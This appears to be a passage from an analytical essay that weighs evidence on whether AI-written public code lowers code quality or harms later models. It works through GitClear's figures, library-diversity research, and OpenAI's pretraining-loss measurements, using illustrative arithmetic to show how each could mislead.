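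These trends don't show that AI caused the change, because the mix of projects may also have changed. Suppose moved lines make up 20% of changes in old projects and 5% in new ones, which have less to reorganize. If new projects go from 20% to 60% of all changes, the overall share of moved lines falls from 17% to 11%, even though the share within each kind of project stays the same. AI could still be an indirect cause if it makes starting a project easier, but the decline wouldn't show that AI writes worse code within a project.

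The 2026 comparison also starts in 2023, when Copilot and ChatGPT were already in use. GitClear found that heavy AI users produced at least four times as much lasting code as non-users, but said this was partly due to existing differences between the developers in each group.

GitClear's commercial interest is another reason for caution. The company sells measurements of code quality, so it benefits when managers worry about code quality. *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* invites readers to have GitClear and GitKraken produce the same data for their own teams. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that some of the trends seem to be leveling off.

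Comparing the same programmer at different times removes some of these problems. Daniotti and colleagues did this for US users and found that programmers tried more libraries when they used more AI. At the average level of AI use in late 2024, they introduced about 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. This is evidence against the simple view that AI tools push everyone towards the same few libraries. The researchers caution that their design is not ideal for identifying causes. For example, a programmer might turn to both AI and new libraries because a project is unfamiliar.

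### From public code to later models

None of these surveys involved training a model on the code it counted, so they can't show whether that code makes later models worse. Song and colleagues simulated the process by retraining models on the output of earlier ones, but they used small models and far less human code than a real collection contains.

A direct test would be to train identical models on equal amounts of public code, one on code from before 2021 and the other on code from 2026. Because the newer code also uses newer libraries, a third model should be trained on 2026 code with contributions signed by AI agents removed. The filtered code would still include unsigned AI code, and projects that use agents may differ in other ways from projects that don't.

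For now, the best-known evidence about later models is that they keep improving. Benchmark scores don't reliably show the effect of public code, because developers select their data and add reinforcement learning after pretraining. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before that later training, is more informative. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026.

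### Prediction loss on OpenAI's own code

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI's figures are for log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is 1.04.

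*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzes OpenAI's measurements of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

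The fastest improvement came while agents' share of public code was growing quickly, which is the opposite of what one would expect if machine-written code were ruining pretraining data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also reports a curve in which Anthropic's loss falls over time.

The shape of OpenAI's curve is less certain than its direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set of held-out code is small and that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. He also notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

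That flat stretch may have a more ordinary explanation than the spread of AI coding tools, which happened at the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. That would explain both the plateau and the sudden improvement without any change in the quality of public code.

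Machine-written code could also affect the test, because it may be easier for models to predict. If its share of the test set grew, every new model would look better. OpenAI's test set rules this out because it is the same for all 13 models.

A fixed evaluation set can still make newer models look better if some of it is machine-written. Suppose humans wrote half the set and an AI model wrote the other half. An older model has a loss of 0.4 on the machine-written half and 0.6 on the human half. A newer model has trained on more output of that kind, so its loss is 0.2 on the machine-written half but still 0.6 on the human half. The average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the newer model is no better on human code. Reporting results separately for code that predates AI tools would show whether this has happened.

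Falling average loss also doesn't rule out early model collapse, in which models get worse at rare cases. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to code that uses rare libraries, and the model's loss on those tokens doubles from 2 to 4. The average rises by only 0.002, which a yearly improvement of 0.156 would hide. Because developers choose what to train on, the loss curve also can't show whether the models would have been better with less machine-written code, or by how much.
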